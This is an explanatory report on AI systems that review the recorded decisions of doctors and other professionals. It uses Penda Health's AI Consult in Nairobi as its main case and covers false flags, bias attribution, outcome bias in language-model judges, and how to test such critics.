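# AI systems that audit the reasoning of human professionals, and the risk of reversed oversight

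## What it means for an AI to audit a professional's reasoning

An AI critic is an AI system that examines a professional's recorded decision or reasoning and reports any problems it finds. These systems now check some of the work of doctors, judges, lenders and auditors, and send their findings to those professionals or to the people above them. This practice fits poorly with the rest of AI governance, in which people are mostly expected to check machines.

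*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check at a clinic in Nairobi. A 17-month-old child had had watery diarrhoea since the morning, with mucus but no blood. The child showed no signs of dehydration, and microscopy had found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and ordered oral rehydration salts, zinc, and metronidazole, a drug that kills certain bacteria and protozoa. AI Consult, a tool built into the clinic's electronic records, then displayed a red alert stating that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a protozoal infection and should be stopped. Clinicians must view and acknowledge a red alert before they can continue. In this case, the clinician removed the metronidazole.

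The clinician could have acknowledged the alert and left the prescription unchanged. A flag is a single objection of this kind, and an override is a decision to proceed despite one.

An AI critic reviews a professional's decision after it has been made and written down. The professional has had to think the case through unaided, and anyone can compare the two judgements afterwards. Much of the discussion of AI in the professions instead concerns systems that give the first opinion, such as software that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray for a radiologist to accept or reject. Other systems decide alone, as when a bank's program declines a card payment without human review. In practice, reviewing and advising overlap. AI Consult runs at several points during a visit, so it criticises the history before the clinician has settled on a treatment, and that criticism also serves as advice on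 the treatment.

### The usual arrangement and its reversal

Human oversight usually means that people supervise an AI while it runs and limit the harm it can do, which is close to the definition in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements by the person's role: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, monitoring and stepping in for exceptions; or over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing an AI's output as the final check. The EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take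 a system out of that class simply by adding a person to the process.

An AI that audits a professional's reasoning reverses the usual roles, in which the professional checks the AI. This alone does not put the AI in charge, since professionals have long used checklists and second readers without answering to them. Oversight is reversed when the AI's verdict becomes the standard and the professional must justify departing from it. A clinician who can dismiss a bad alert without explaining why is still supervising the tool. But if the clinician must write a paragraph to keep a prescription and can drop it with one click, then even if official policy says otherwise, the tool is supervising the clinician.

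The reversal of oversight has three degrees. A private flag goes only to the professional and takes a moment's attention. A recorded flag also goes to a superior, or into a file that a superior can search. The professional can still override it, but each override is recorded, and someone may count them. With a binding flag, the professional must either answer in writing before the work can go on or simply comply. Chinese courts that use alerts for judgments that depart from similar cases have moved some way along this scale.

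An organisation can move from one degree to the next without changing the software. On its own, AI Consult's pop-up is a private flag. But Penda Health, which runs the clinics, logged the alerts and calculated a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final rating of some part of the visit was still red. It showed clinicians their own rates and which tenth of their peer group they fell into, and followed up with coaching. Korom and colleagues present this as positive encouragement, and it did not forbid overrides. However, the rate does not distinguish a well-founded override from an unread warning, so a clinician who is often right to override the AI looks the same on this measure as one who never opens the alerts.

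Article 6(3) of the AI Act depends on the same difference. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it exempts some systems from the high-risk class, including those that detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns" and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The related recital gives the example of software that works from a teacher's grading pattern. The exemption depends on somebody reviewing the software's flag before it affects the assessment. If a school made teachers change their marks to match the software, the reason for the exemption would no longer apply, even though the software was the same. The European Commission notes that the exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which may well include a critic that keeps a running score on each named professional.

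### Watching and stopping

In everyday English, "oversight" can mean either watching someone's work or having the power to stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate the two. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event and can prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for work that happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and that detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight intended to prevent harm therefore also requires control. They warn that a person whose job is to approve what a machine has already decided adds only a "veneer" of human oversight.

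The distinction between oversight and control separates uses of AI critics that look alike. An AI that reviews closed loan files once a month exercises oversight of the lenders, because they have already paid out the money. An alert that appears before a pharmacy dispenses a drug comes early enough for control. The clinician keeps that control if the alert is private, but a binding alert transfers it to the software.

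People also need control over an AI that audits their reasoning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist notices a false finding, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report, while a clinical lead has the power to suspend the tool. A professional under reversed oversight may keep the first three powers but lose the power to intervene, and so see that the AI is wrong but be unable to act. Formal permission to intervene is not enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that people have real authority only if overriding the AI does not harm their careers.

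### How an AI critic arrives at a criticism

AI Consult runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Penda's staff wrote standing instructions that give the model a role, describe the Kenyan setting, define green (no concern), yellow (moderate concern) and red (a safety-critical problem), and work through an example of each. The software then adds the patient's details, including age, vital signs, notes, test results and diagnosis, and the model generates one colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. The instructions for judging treatment list unnecessary medicines among the grounds for red, so the metronidazole alert was based partly on the clinic's own standard. Rewriting the instructions changes that standard. For example, Penda loosened the threshold after early versions raised too many red alerts over incomplete patient histories.

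The model works only from the written record. In the Nairobi case, the record contained a prescription and a negative stool test, but not the reason for the prescription, which might have been habit, a request from the mother, or a suspicion that one stool sample had missed a parasite. An AI critic can test whether a conclusion fits the recorded facts, but it can only guess at the thinking that connects them, so saying that it audits someone's "reasoning" always slightly overstates what it does.

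A small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) illustrates how far a written record can differ from the judgement behind it. Four human reviewers had scored a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, at 3, 6, 6 and 8. An AI read their written reviews and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8. Two of the reviewers had apparently written more kindly than they scored. They may have been polite or careless, or they may have had doubts they didn't write down, and there is no way to tell which from the text. An AI critic that reported an inconsistency would be right about the documents but might misjudge the reviewers. In the reverse test, four human supervisors scored the paper from an AI-written review and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the AI's own score from that review was 8. The test covered only one paper, so it provides little evidence of how often such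 gaps occur.

### False flags, missed errors and deference

An AI critic can object to sound work (a false flag) or overlook a real fault (a missed error). Making it more sensitive reduces missed errors but increases false flags. Korom and colleagues provide a rough measure of both. Independent physicians who knew nothing of AI Consult rated a sample of visits. They found a treatment error in 68.1% of the visits where the final verdict on treatment was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green. The verdicts were therefore informative, but by the physicians' ratings, nearly a third of the red ones were false flags and a third of the green ones were missed errors.

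These percentages need some caution because the physicians judged the treatment as a whole, not the particular objection, and their ratings were not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A false flag causes harm when someone acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and AHRQ associates it with time pressure and heavy workloads, which also make AI tools attractive. People also watch a system less closely when it seldom fails, so they miss the rare failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Giving a person the final decision doesn't solve the problem.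 *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research that finds overreliance even where people keep formal authority. Human overseers of AI often fail for these reasons.

Deference means giving up one's own judgement for the AI's, whether or not the AI is right. It is broader than automation bias, which is one cause of it; incentives are another. A clinician may examine an alert carefully, conclude that it is mistaken, and comply anyway because they would have to explain an override to a superior. Training in how to spot an AI's errors would not help in this case, because the clinician already knows the alert is wrong.

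### Two opposed concerns

The case for AI critics starts with how often professionals make mistakes. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) repeats an estimate that medication errors in England cause 712 deaths a year and contribute to 1,708 more. Professional independence is a poor reason to leave a small child on an unnecessary drug. Colleagues could catch some mistakes, but their reviews are slow and patchy. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, while the study there needed 108 physicians to rate 5,666 visits, and the physicians often disagreed with one another. Software can check every file within seconds of the clinician's typing.

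However, an AI critic can be wrong and still sound authoritative, because a language model writes just as fluently and confidently when its objection is mistaken as when it is sound. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that researchers at the university found a dangerously high drug dose and misread research in the output of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions. OpenEvidence does not audit anyone, but if an auditing tool flagged a correct prescription as an error and recommended that dose instead, it would push a careful clinician towards harming the patient.

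It is also hard to predict where such mistakes will occur. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they excel at some hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones. Good work on hard cases is fair evidence that a human reviewer is competent on easy ones, but that inference is unsafe for an AI. A single fault in an AI's instructions can also cause the same error in every clinic on the same day. Bone points out that prescribing errors remain a significant source of preventable harm even though hospitals across England's health service already use electronic prescribing with built-in checks.

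Both concerns can apply to the same tool, and both leave out the patient, defendant or borrower. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that these people need the opportunity to understand and question a decision, however the professional and the machine divide it.

### The decisions a deploying organisation has to take

Which concern wins out depends a good deal on the organisation that puts the critic to use, which the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, calls the deployer. Clinics, courts and financial firms face much the same decisions:

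1. What may the AI judge, and against what? A guideline, past cases, an expert panel or the eventual outcome can each serve as the reference standard, and they do not always agree. The organisation also has to test the flags before anyone relies on them, especially those that blame a decision on a named thinking error.
2. Where in the work does the critic run? In Nairobi an alert that came too early lacked the facts, and one that came too late reached a clinician who had already explained the plan to the patient. Shadow mode, in which the critic runs and records its flags without showing them to anyone at work, allows a trial first.
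3. How does the criticism appear on the screen, so that professionals neither obey it by reflex nor click it away?
4. Who sees the verdicts? This is the choice between private, recorded and binding flags, and it determines how far oversight reverses.
5. Who answers when the critic is wrong: the professional who complied, the superior who insisted, the organisation, or the developer?
6. Who stays able to check the critic? A professional who has stopped making the judgement unaided may no longer be able to tell a false flag from a true one.

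## Choosing what the AI may judge, and testing its accusations of bias

In the Nairobi case, AI Consult objected to a prescription, and anyone with the treatment guideline could check the objection. With different instructions, the same software might have told the clinician that they had settled on an infection too early and stopped looking for other causes. That would have been a bias attribution, a claim that a decision came from a named thinking error. Both objections concern the same line of the same record, but the claim about the clinician's thinking is far harder to check. An organisation therefore has to decide which kinds of objection its critic may raise before it can sensibly assess the critic's accuracy.

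### From missing facts to thinking errors

The easiest objection to verify is that the record lacks something. If a critic reports that a child's file contains no weight, someone can open the file and check. The main difficulty is knowing whose omission it was. Some clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and *One note in three* (2026) lists 618 errors in notes from three such products. A critic reading one of these notes may blame the clinician for the scribe's mistake. The clinician's signature doesn't show whose mistake it was, because people overlook errors in notes they approve. *One note in three* cites a software vendor's test in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%, although some of that gap may be false flags by the automated reviewer.

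Factual checks also become less reliable when the critic has to infer the fact. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an AI judge decided whether passages of generated medical text stated that a patient had a particular diagnosis, and a person labelled 300 of the passages without seeing the judge's answers. The judge missed no diagnosis, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, 15 of them based on symptoms alone. Of the 33 positive verdicts based on more than symptoms, 29 were right.

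A breach of a guideline takes more work to verify, because the reviewer must find the right guideline and decide whether it covers the patient, but people can do this fairly consistently. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 answered questions about real cancer notes, and clinicians compared its recommendations with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. Two reviewers rated each recommendation, and their agreement had a kappa above 0.8. They needed a middle category, "alternative", for advice that departed from the guideline or was incomplete but was still appropriate. A critic that checks advice only against the guideline will flag all such cases, correctly identifying the breach but wrongly implying that the care was inappropriate.

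Whether a conclusion is doubtful depends on the whole case, and experts often disagree about it, as the physicians who rated the Nairobi visits did. The eventual outcome is an imperfect reference standard, although it looks more objective, because it can be bad after a sound decision or good after a careless one. *Beyond Individual Fault* (2026), on medical liability in obstetrics, distinguishes what was ultimately present from what a clinician could reasonably have detected at the time. Many decisions also have no outcome to compare, as when a lender refuses a borrower and nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid.

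To confirm a thinking error, a reviewer must establish why the person reached their conclusion. Suppose a doctor treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and misses a clot in the lung. The doctor may have settled on pneumonia too early, may not have known that clots can present this way, or may have considered a clot and dismissed it for a reason they never wrote down. The doctor's note would be the same in all three cases. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 editorial in which Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan write that apparent biases may often be gaps in knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know how clots present needs to be taught, and a warning about premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it) won't help. Rodman and Zwaan also defend mental shortcuts, which let experienced clinicians recognise a familiar illness quickly and usually correctly,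 though in written notes this can look identical to premature closure.

Some biases do not show in a text. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests whether language models can find passages in news articles that exploit a reader's biases. It leaves out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because that bias depends on a particular reader's beliefs and cannot be located in any passage. An AI critic that accuses a doctor of confirmation bias faces the same problem. It would need to know what the doctor believed before the evidence came in, and few notes record that.

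### What a written note can support

Software can usefully score how well clinicians write up their reasoning. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) describes the development and validation of such scoring at two US institutions. But these scores measure the quality of the note, which can differ from the quality of the reasoning behind it. A good clinician may write only four words at the end of a long shift, and a weak one may write a persuasive justification for a decision already made. Clinicians also write notes to inform the next doctor, support a bill, or protect themselves against complaints, and none of these purposes requires a full record of their doubts.

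*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) proposes a system that keeps a fuller record. It includes the diagnoses the clinician considered and the findings they used, left out or deferred in choosing between them. It also includes the clinician's confidence before they saw the AI's suggestions, and how that confidence changed as evidence arrived. The clinician can correct the system's interpretation and add what the record still lacks, such as bedside observations, the patient's preferences, or a shortage of local equipment. The review is private and optional, and the system doesn't record refusals. Ordinary clinical notes contain little of this material, and clinicians would need time to supply it.

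### Physicians' attempts to identify biases

Many writers on diagnostic error treat cognitive biases as a main cause of it. If they are right, physicians who know the common biases should be able to find them in a case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this with 37 physicians recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members they presumed to be experts. According to Jason Frank's review for *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, the 37 were among 71 eligible respondents.

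Each physician read eight ambiguous cases in which a doctor evaluated a patient and reached a diagnosis, then chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The diagnostic work was identical in both versions of each case, so any difference in the biases reported had to come from the ending.

The physicians' agreement on individual biases was close to chance, with kappa ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. They reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied an error, but only 1.75 when it implied a correct diagnosis. They reported individual biases between 73% and 125% more often after a bad ending. Frank adds that only 8% of reviewers saw a diagnostic error when the outcome fitted the original diagnosis, compared with 60% when it did not.

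The study is small, and Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may have lacked detail and that the literature defines both the biases and the experts loosely. Kappa can also understate agreement when a category is rare. Fettach and De Bie's two annotators agreed about one rare category in 45 of 50 articles, yet their kappa for it was only 0.23. Rarity might explain a low kappa for one or two of the biases that Zwaan and colleagues listed, but it is a poor explanation for all of them. The other weaknesses apply equally to an AI critic, which also works from records that lack detail and uses the same loose definitions.

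There is therefore no agreed human standard for scoring an AI's bias attributions. If a critic reports anchoring (giving too much weight to an early piece of information) and one expert agrees while another doesn't, the critic's "accuracy" depends on which expert the tester asked. A panel vote would produce an official answer without making it more likely to be true. Training the critic on physicians' labels would be worse, because it would build the physicians' hindsight bias into the software.

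Kenaston and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their annotators classified errors with a kappa of at least 0.85, using categories that included anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure. They turned each bias into a question about the text. "Confirmation bias", for example, meant that the reasoning did not check whether a piece of information was appropriate for the answer. The annotators also had unusually complete material, because GPT-4 had written out its reasoning step by step on request. A hospital could write a similar rubric for its own notes, and its reviewers might well agree. But they would be agreeing that a check is missing from the note, so the critic should report the missing check and say nothing about the doctor's mind. A colleague can confirm or refute "The note doesn't mention a clot in the lung as a possible cause of the breathlessness", but not "You anchored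 on pneumonia".

### How outcomes distort judgement

Later experiments confirm that people judge identical work more harshly when it ends badly. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four emergency cases. Each doctor read a version with a good outcome, a bad one or none. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% called the care adequate after a good outcome, 84% when no outcome was given, and only 44% after a bad one. The effect disappeared in a headache case where the care was excellent. Outcomes thus mattered most where the quality of the care was debatable, which is also where an organisation would most want a second opinion.

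van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, found the same effect in supervisors of trainee doctors. Sixty-two supervisors marked six cases out of 10. In every case the trainee had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis, but in one version the patient recovered anyway. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed according to the trainee's luck.

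The outcome lowered the supervisors' marks, but hardly any of their comments mentioned it. About 97% of their points concerned the trainee's process, so anyone reading the feedback would have taken it for a fair assessment of reasoning. Writing the feedback didn't correct the marks either, since the supervisors changed little when they scored the trainees again afterwards. An AI critic might also give reasons that refer only to the decision when the outcome had influenced its verdict, and reading its explanations would not reveal that influence.

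### Language models as judges of decisions

The first prominent test of this in medical AI is now dated, but its result was extreme. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, wrote ten short clinical scenarios, each in two versions designed to expose one bias. They had GPT-4 answer in the roles of 500 different clinicians, as Petrova (2025) explains in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. GPT-4 rated a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in 0% when the patient did well, although the clinical facts before the outcome were the same.

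GPT-4 was about 94% accurate on problems involving base rates (how common a disease is in the group tested), which clinicians often get wrong. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a different pattern of biases, some of them opposite to the human ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that an AI critic will make a doctor's typical mistakes, or that one model's test results will hold for another.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have only partly improved on this. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compares the answers of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with those of 2,507 physicians in ten scenarios. One model mitigated six of the ten biases. Hindsight bias persisted across the models, and their answers differed significantly from the physicians' in every scenario.

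The model that mitigated six biases also gave inflexible answers. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers vary more. Inflexibility is a problem in an AI that critiques professionals because people tend to take consistency as a sign of competence. A model that repeats one debatable opinion in every similar case will look more reliable than a panel of doctors who disagree for good reasons.

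*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* (2025) used 1,273 case vignettes to compare two openly available models with their reasoning versions. Reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either model. Newer models may do better, but hindsight bias persisted through one generation of improvement, so a buyer should ask for a test of the particular model being sold.

These experiments measured whether a model's own judgement is biased. Kenaston and colleagues tested something closer to a critic's task by asking three language models to classify the errors in GPT-4's reasoning about cancer notes. The three models correctly labelled 25% to 44% of the true mistakes and flagged 5% to 13% of the sound answers, depending on the model and the method of questioning. They were better at detecting an error than at classifying it. A critic with these abilities might reasonably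 ask a colleague to look again at a case, but it should not name the type of error.

Fettach and De Bie suggest why the labels fail. Six leading models read 50 news articles and tried to locate the passages that would trigger a reader's biases. The best model scored 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, while two trained people scored 0.50 when their answers were compared with each other. On average, the models reported authority bias, where a source's standing takes the place of evidence, in 30 articles, although the agreed answer was 19. They apparently reacted to an expert being quoted without checking whether the article also gave evidence for the expert's claim. A model might similarly flag the phrase "classic presentation" in a clinical note as anchoring, even if the doctor had gone on to test for the alternatives.

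No published study appears to measure how often a critic in live use wrongly attributes a bias to a professional. The available figures come from written vignettes, news articles and reasoning produced by other AI systems. Rodman and Zwaan note in their editorial that vignettes are often written to lure the reader into a particular error, so they show that a bias can occur but not how often it does. Until someone measures this, an organisation that lets its critic name thinking errors won't know how often those accusations are false.

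### Fuller records and more false alarms

A study from September 2026 gives some reason to doubt that professionals who explain their decisions carefully will receive fewer false flags. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as price and good service, and was either correct or broke exactly one of them. The models could always see the evidence needed to find the fault. The researchers varied the account of how the AI had reached its answer, from no account to a long one that claimed to have verified every criterion.

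Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. When the evidence wasn't labelled by restaurant, the false alarm rate on correct work rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The effect varied greatly between models. The rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

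Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. If H is the share of faulty work that a judge rejects, F is the share of correct work that it rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells faulty work from correct work. The criterion measures how much evidence of a fault the judge requires before rejecting work, and a more negative value means it requires less. As the accounts grew longer, sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The models recognised errors about as well as before, but they rejected work on weaker evidence. A single accuracy score would not have shown this, so a buyer should always ask for the false-alarm rate separately.

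The stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms on unlabelled evidence was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding a label eliminated that objection and cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate under the longest account from 96% to 65%. Many of the remaining false alarms came from treating a point as false when no review confirmed it. A supervisor couldn't have used Qwen3-Next's stated confidence to filter them out, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model rejected correct work and 94.9 when the model accepted correct work.

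The study audited the output of AI systems, so we can only infer that its findings apply to human records. If they do, a doctor who writes a thorough note will attract more false flags than a colleague who writes two lines, and both will soon learn to write less. An organisation can easily check for this effect by giving its critic a short and a long note on the same sound decision. It can also label each test result with the problem it relates to, which should help human readers too.

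### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate critic can be wrong in most of its flags, because sound decisions usually far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose a critic reviews 400 consultations, of which 5% contain a fault. It detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound consultations. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 faulty consultations and 38 of the 380 sound ones, so only 18 of its 56 flags (32%) are correct.

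In general, if p is the share of decisions that are faulty, d is the share of faults that the critic detects, and f is the share of sound decisions that it flags, then:

Share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the answer depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Share of consultations with a fault | True flags in 400 | False flags in 400 | Share of flags that are right |
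|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 | about 40 | 8% |
| 5% | 18 | 38 | 32% |
| 20% | 72 | 32 | 69% |
| 50% | 180 | 20 | 90% |

So the better the professionals are, the larger the share of the critic's flags that are wrong. A department head who assumes that most flags are justified will be most unfair to the most careful staff. The table also shows how a vendor can truthfully report that 90% of its critic's flags are right, using a test set in which half the cases were faulty, and a hospital can then find that only a third are right.

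When only 5% of the work is faulty, better detection barely helps. A critic that caught every fault would add two true flags, but only 34% of its flags would be right. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise that share to 49%. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the harm from each kind of error. In their example, half the work is faulty, and the detailed accounts are worth having only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% of the work were faulty, the same error rates would raise that figure to about 285.

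The formula can't produce a result for bias attributions, because p would be the share of decisions that the named bias caused, and nobody knows that share. The physicians Zwaan and colleagues tested could not have estimated it consistently.

In their editorial, Rodman and Zwaan object to relying on detection and false-alarm rates at all. They argue that these rates suit a fixed classifier, whereas a language model's performance shifts with context, and that the useful test is whether a clinician working with the AI does better than a clinician alone. The warning about context is sound, so an organisation must measure the rates on its own records and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. But comparing clinicians with and without the AI can't replace counting false flags, because only the count will reveal whether some doctors are acquiring a record of errors they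 didn't make, even if patients are better off on average.

### Testing the critic before anyone relies on it

The test needs past records that reviewers have sorted into sound and faulty without knowing how the cases ended. The sound records matter most, because any flag the AI raises on them is a false alarm. They should include ordinary cases, difficult cases, and some in which the professional departed from a guideline for a good reason. Mixing the sound and faulty records without labels also tests the people who review the AI's flags. If they endorse its objections to sound work, they are deferring to it.

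The number of sound cases limits what the test can establish. In *One note in three*, a human check upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, or 95.2%, but the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be between 77% and 99%. Similarly, a critic that raises no false flags in 30 sound cases might still have a false-alarm rate near 10%. If it raises none in 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

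Each record should stop at the moment of the decision. The tester removes the outcome and anything that hints at it, such as a later scan, a readmission or a letter of complaint. The tester should also remove earlier verdicts on the work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database transfer had arrived, but still failed the work because of a false criticism in a note from an "expert" pre-screening. A supervisor's remark in a doctor's file could have the same effect.

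Telling the critic to ignore such material is a weak substitute for removing it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that an explicit warning about earlier scores did not reduce their influence in the case tested. In RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a confident but wrong expert statement cut ten models' average accuracy on text-based radiology questions from 84.8% to 63.7%. Instructing the models to find and disregard misleading cues recovered only part of the accuracy lost to this and other biased prompts.

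In live use, outcomes may reach the critic anyway, especially if the organisation uses it to review incidents. The tester can measure their effect by swapping outcomes on identical records, as van Sassen and colleagues did in their study of supervisors. The critic reviews each record in separate runs with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome. If a flag appears more often with the bad outcome, the outcome must be responsible, because it is the only difference. The version with no outcome shows the direction of the bias. In the abdominal pain case that Plaum and colleagues used, a bad outcome made adequate care look poor. In their chest pain case, the care was poor but a good outcome made it look better: 24% of doctors who were told of the good outcome called the care adequate, compared with 8% of those who were told no outcome. A critic with this second bias would miss dangerous care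 when the patient happened to do well.

The tester should also run each record several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Chen and colleagues repeated every judgement three times. One model, MiniMax M2.5, changed its decision in about 17% of the sets of three, while the two Claude models did so in about 1%. A flag that disappears on the next run doesn't justify an entry in someone's personnel file. A stable flag may still be wrong, so the tester needs the sound cases as well.

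Finally, the tester can compare groups of professionals by changing only the name, gender or job title on a sound record and checking whether the flags change. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested 550 sentences in 27 versions each and found that moral judgements in six families of models shifted with gender and pronoun alone. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models' explanations for success and failure shifted when both the outcome and the person's gender changed, which is a particular worry for software that explains why a professional went wrong. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled simply as human, so a critic might go easier on a consultant than on a nurse who wrote the same note.

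Swapping group labels will miss differences that come from how people write, such as in short notes or in a second language. To find those differences, the tester has to take real records with sound reasoning from each group and compare how often the AI flags them. Comparing total flags won't work, because a doctor who sees sicker patients may make more real errors and also face more borderline decisions, and the total would combine the two.

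## Fitting an AI critic into live medical care: the Nairobi clinics

An AI critic that does well on old records may still fail in a clinic, where its flags interrupt consultations, sometimes arrive late, and sometimes recommend steps the clinic can't take. Penda Health had most of these problems with AI Consult, and researchers have published an unusual amount about how Penda dealt with them.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then treat patients on their own. Korom and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to support them with software. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built fixed rules into its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other quality-improvement work, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year,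 but they covered only a narrow range of problems. In February 2024, Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which reviewed a visit when the clinician pressed a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. A clinician who is confident and wrong also has no reason to request a review. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically.

### How a check runs

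A check starts when the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another part of the record. The software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o everything entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, along with Penda's standing instructions and a summary of the relevant guidelines. The clinician carries on working while the model assesses the record. In the 2025 study, the software ran an average of between seven and eight checks per visit.

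Green appears as a tick and yellow as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Only red interrupts the work, with a window the clinician must acknowledge. If the clinician then changes the entry, the check runs again. The colour usually improves if the change dealt with the objection.

Penda's first design had only the red window. Penda later added yellow because many worthwhile corrections were not urgent enough to justify an interruption, and green because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. Yellow alerts can still lead to serious diagnoses. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold. A yellow alert, a bell that clinicians can ignore, flagged his fast heart rate. If the clinical officer had ignored it, the boy would have gone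 home. Instead, the officer listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

### What went wrong first

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. The record would have been fuller by then, but clinicians found it awkward to take back a plan they had just explained. Checking each field as the clinician left it avoided this problem but could cause repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field opened while the clinician was still typing, closing it counted as leaving the current field. The software then checked the half-written note, found it incomplete, and opened another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that closing an alert no longer triggered a check.

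Setting the threshold for a red alert was harder because AI Consult has no numerical setting for it. Penda could adjust it only through the wording and examples in its instructions. Penda wanted a red alert whenever vital signs such as temperature were missing, since clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. It had to be more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because asking and recording every missing question, though medically reasonable, would have changed the clinicians' work too much. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the tool objected to missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

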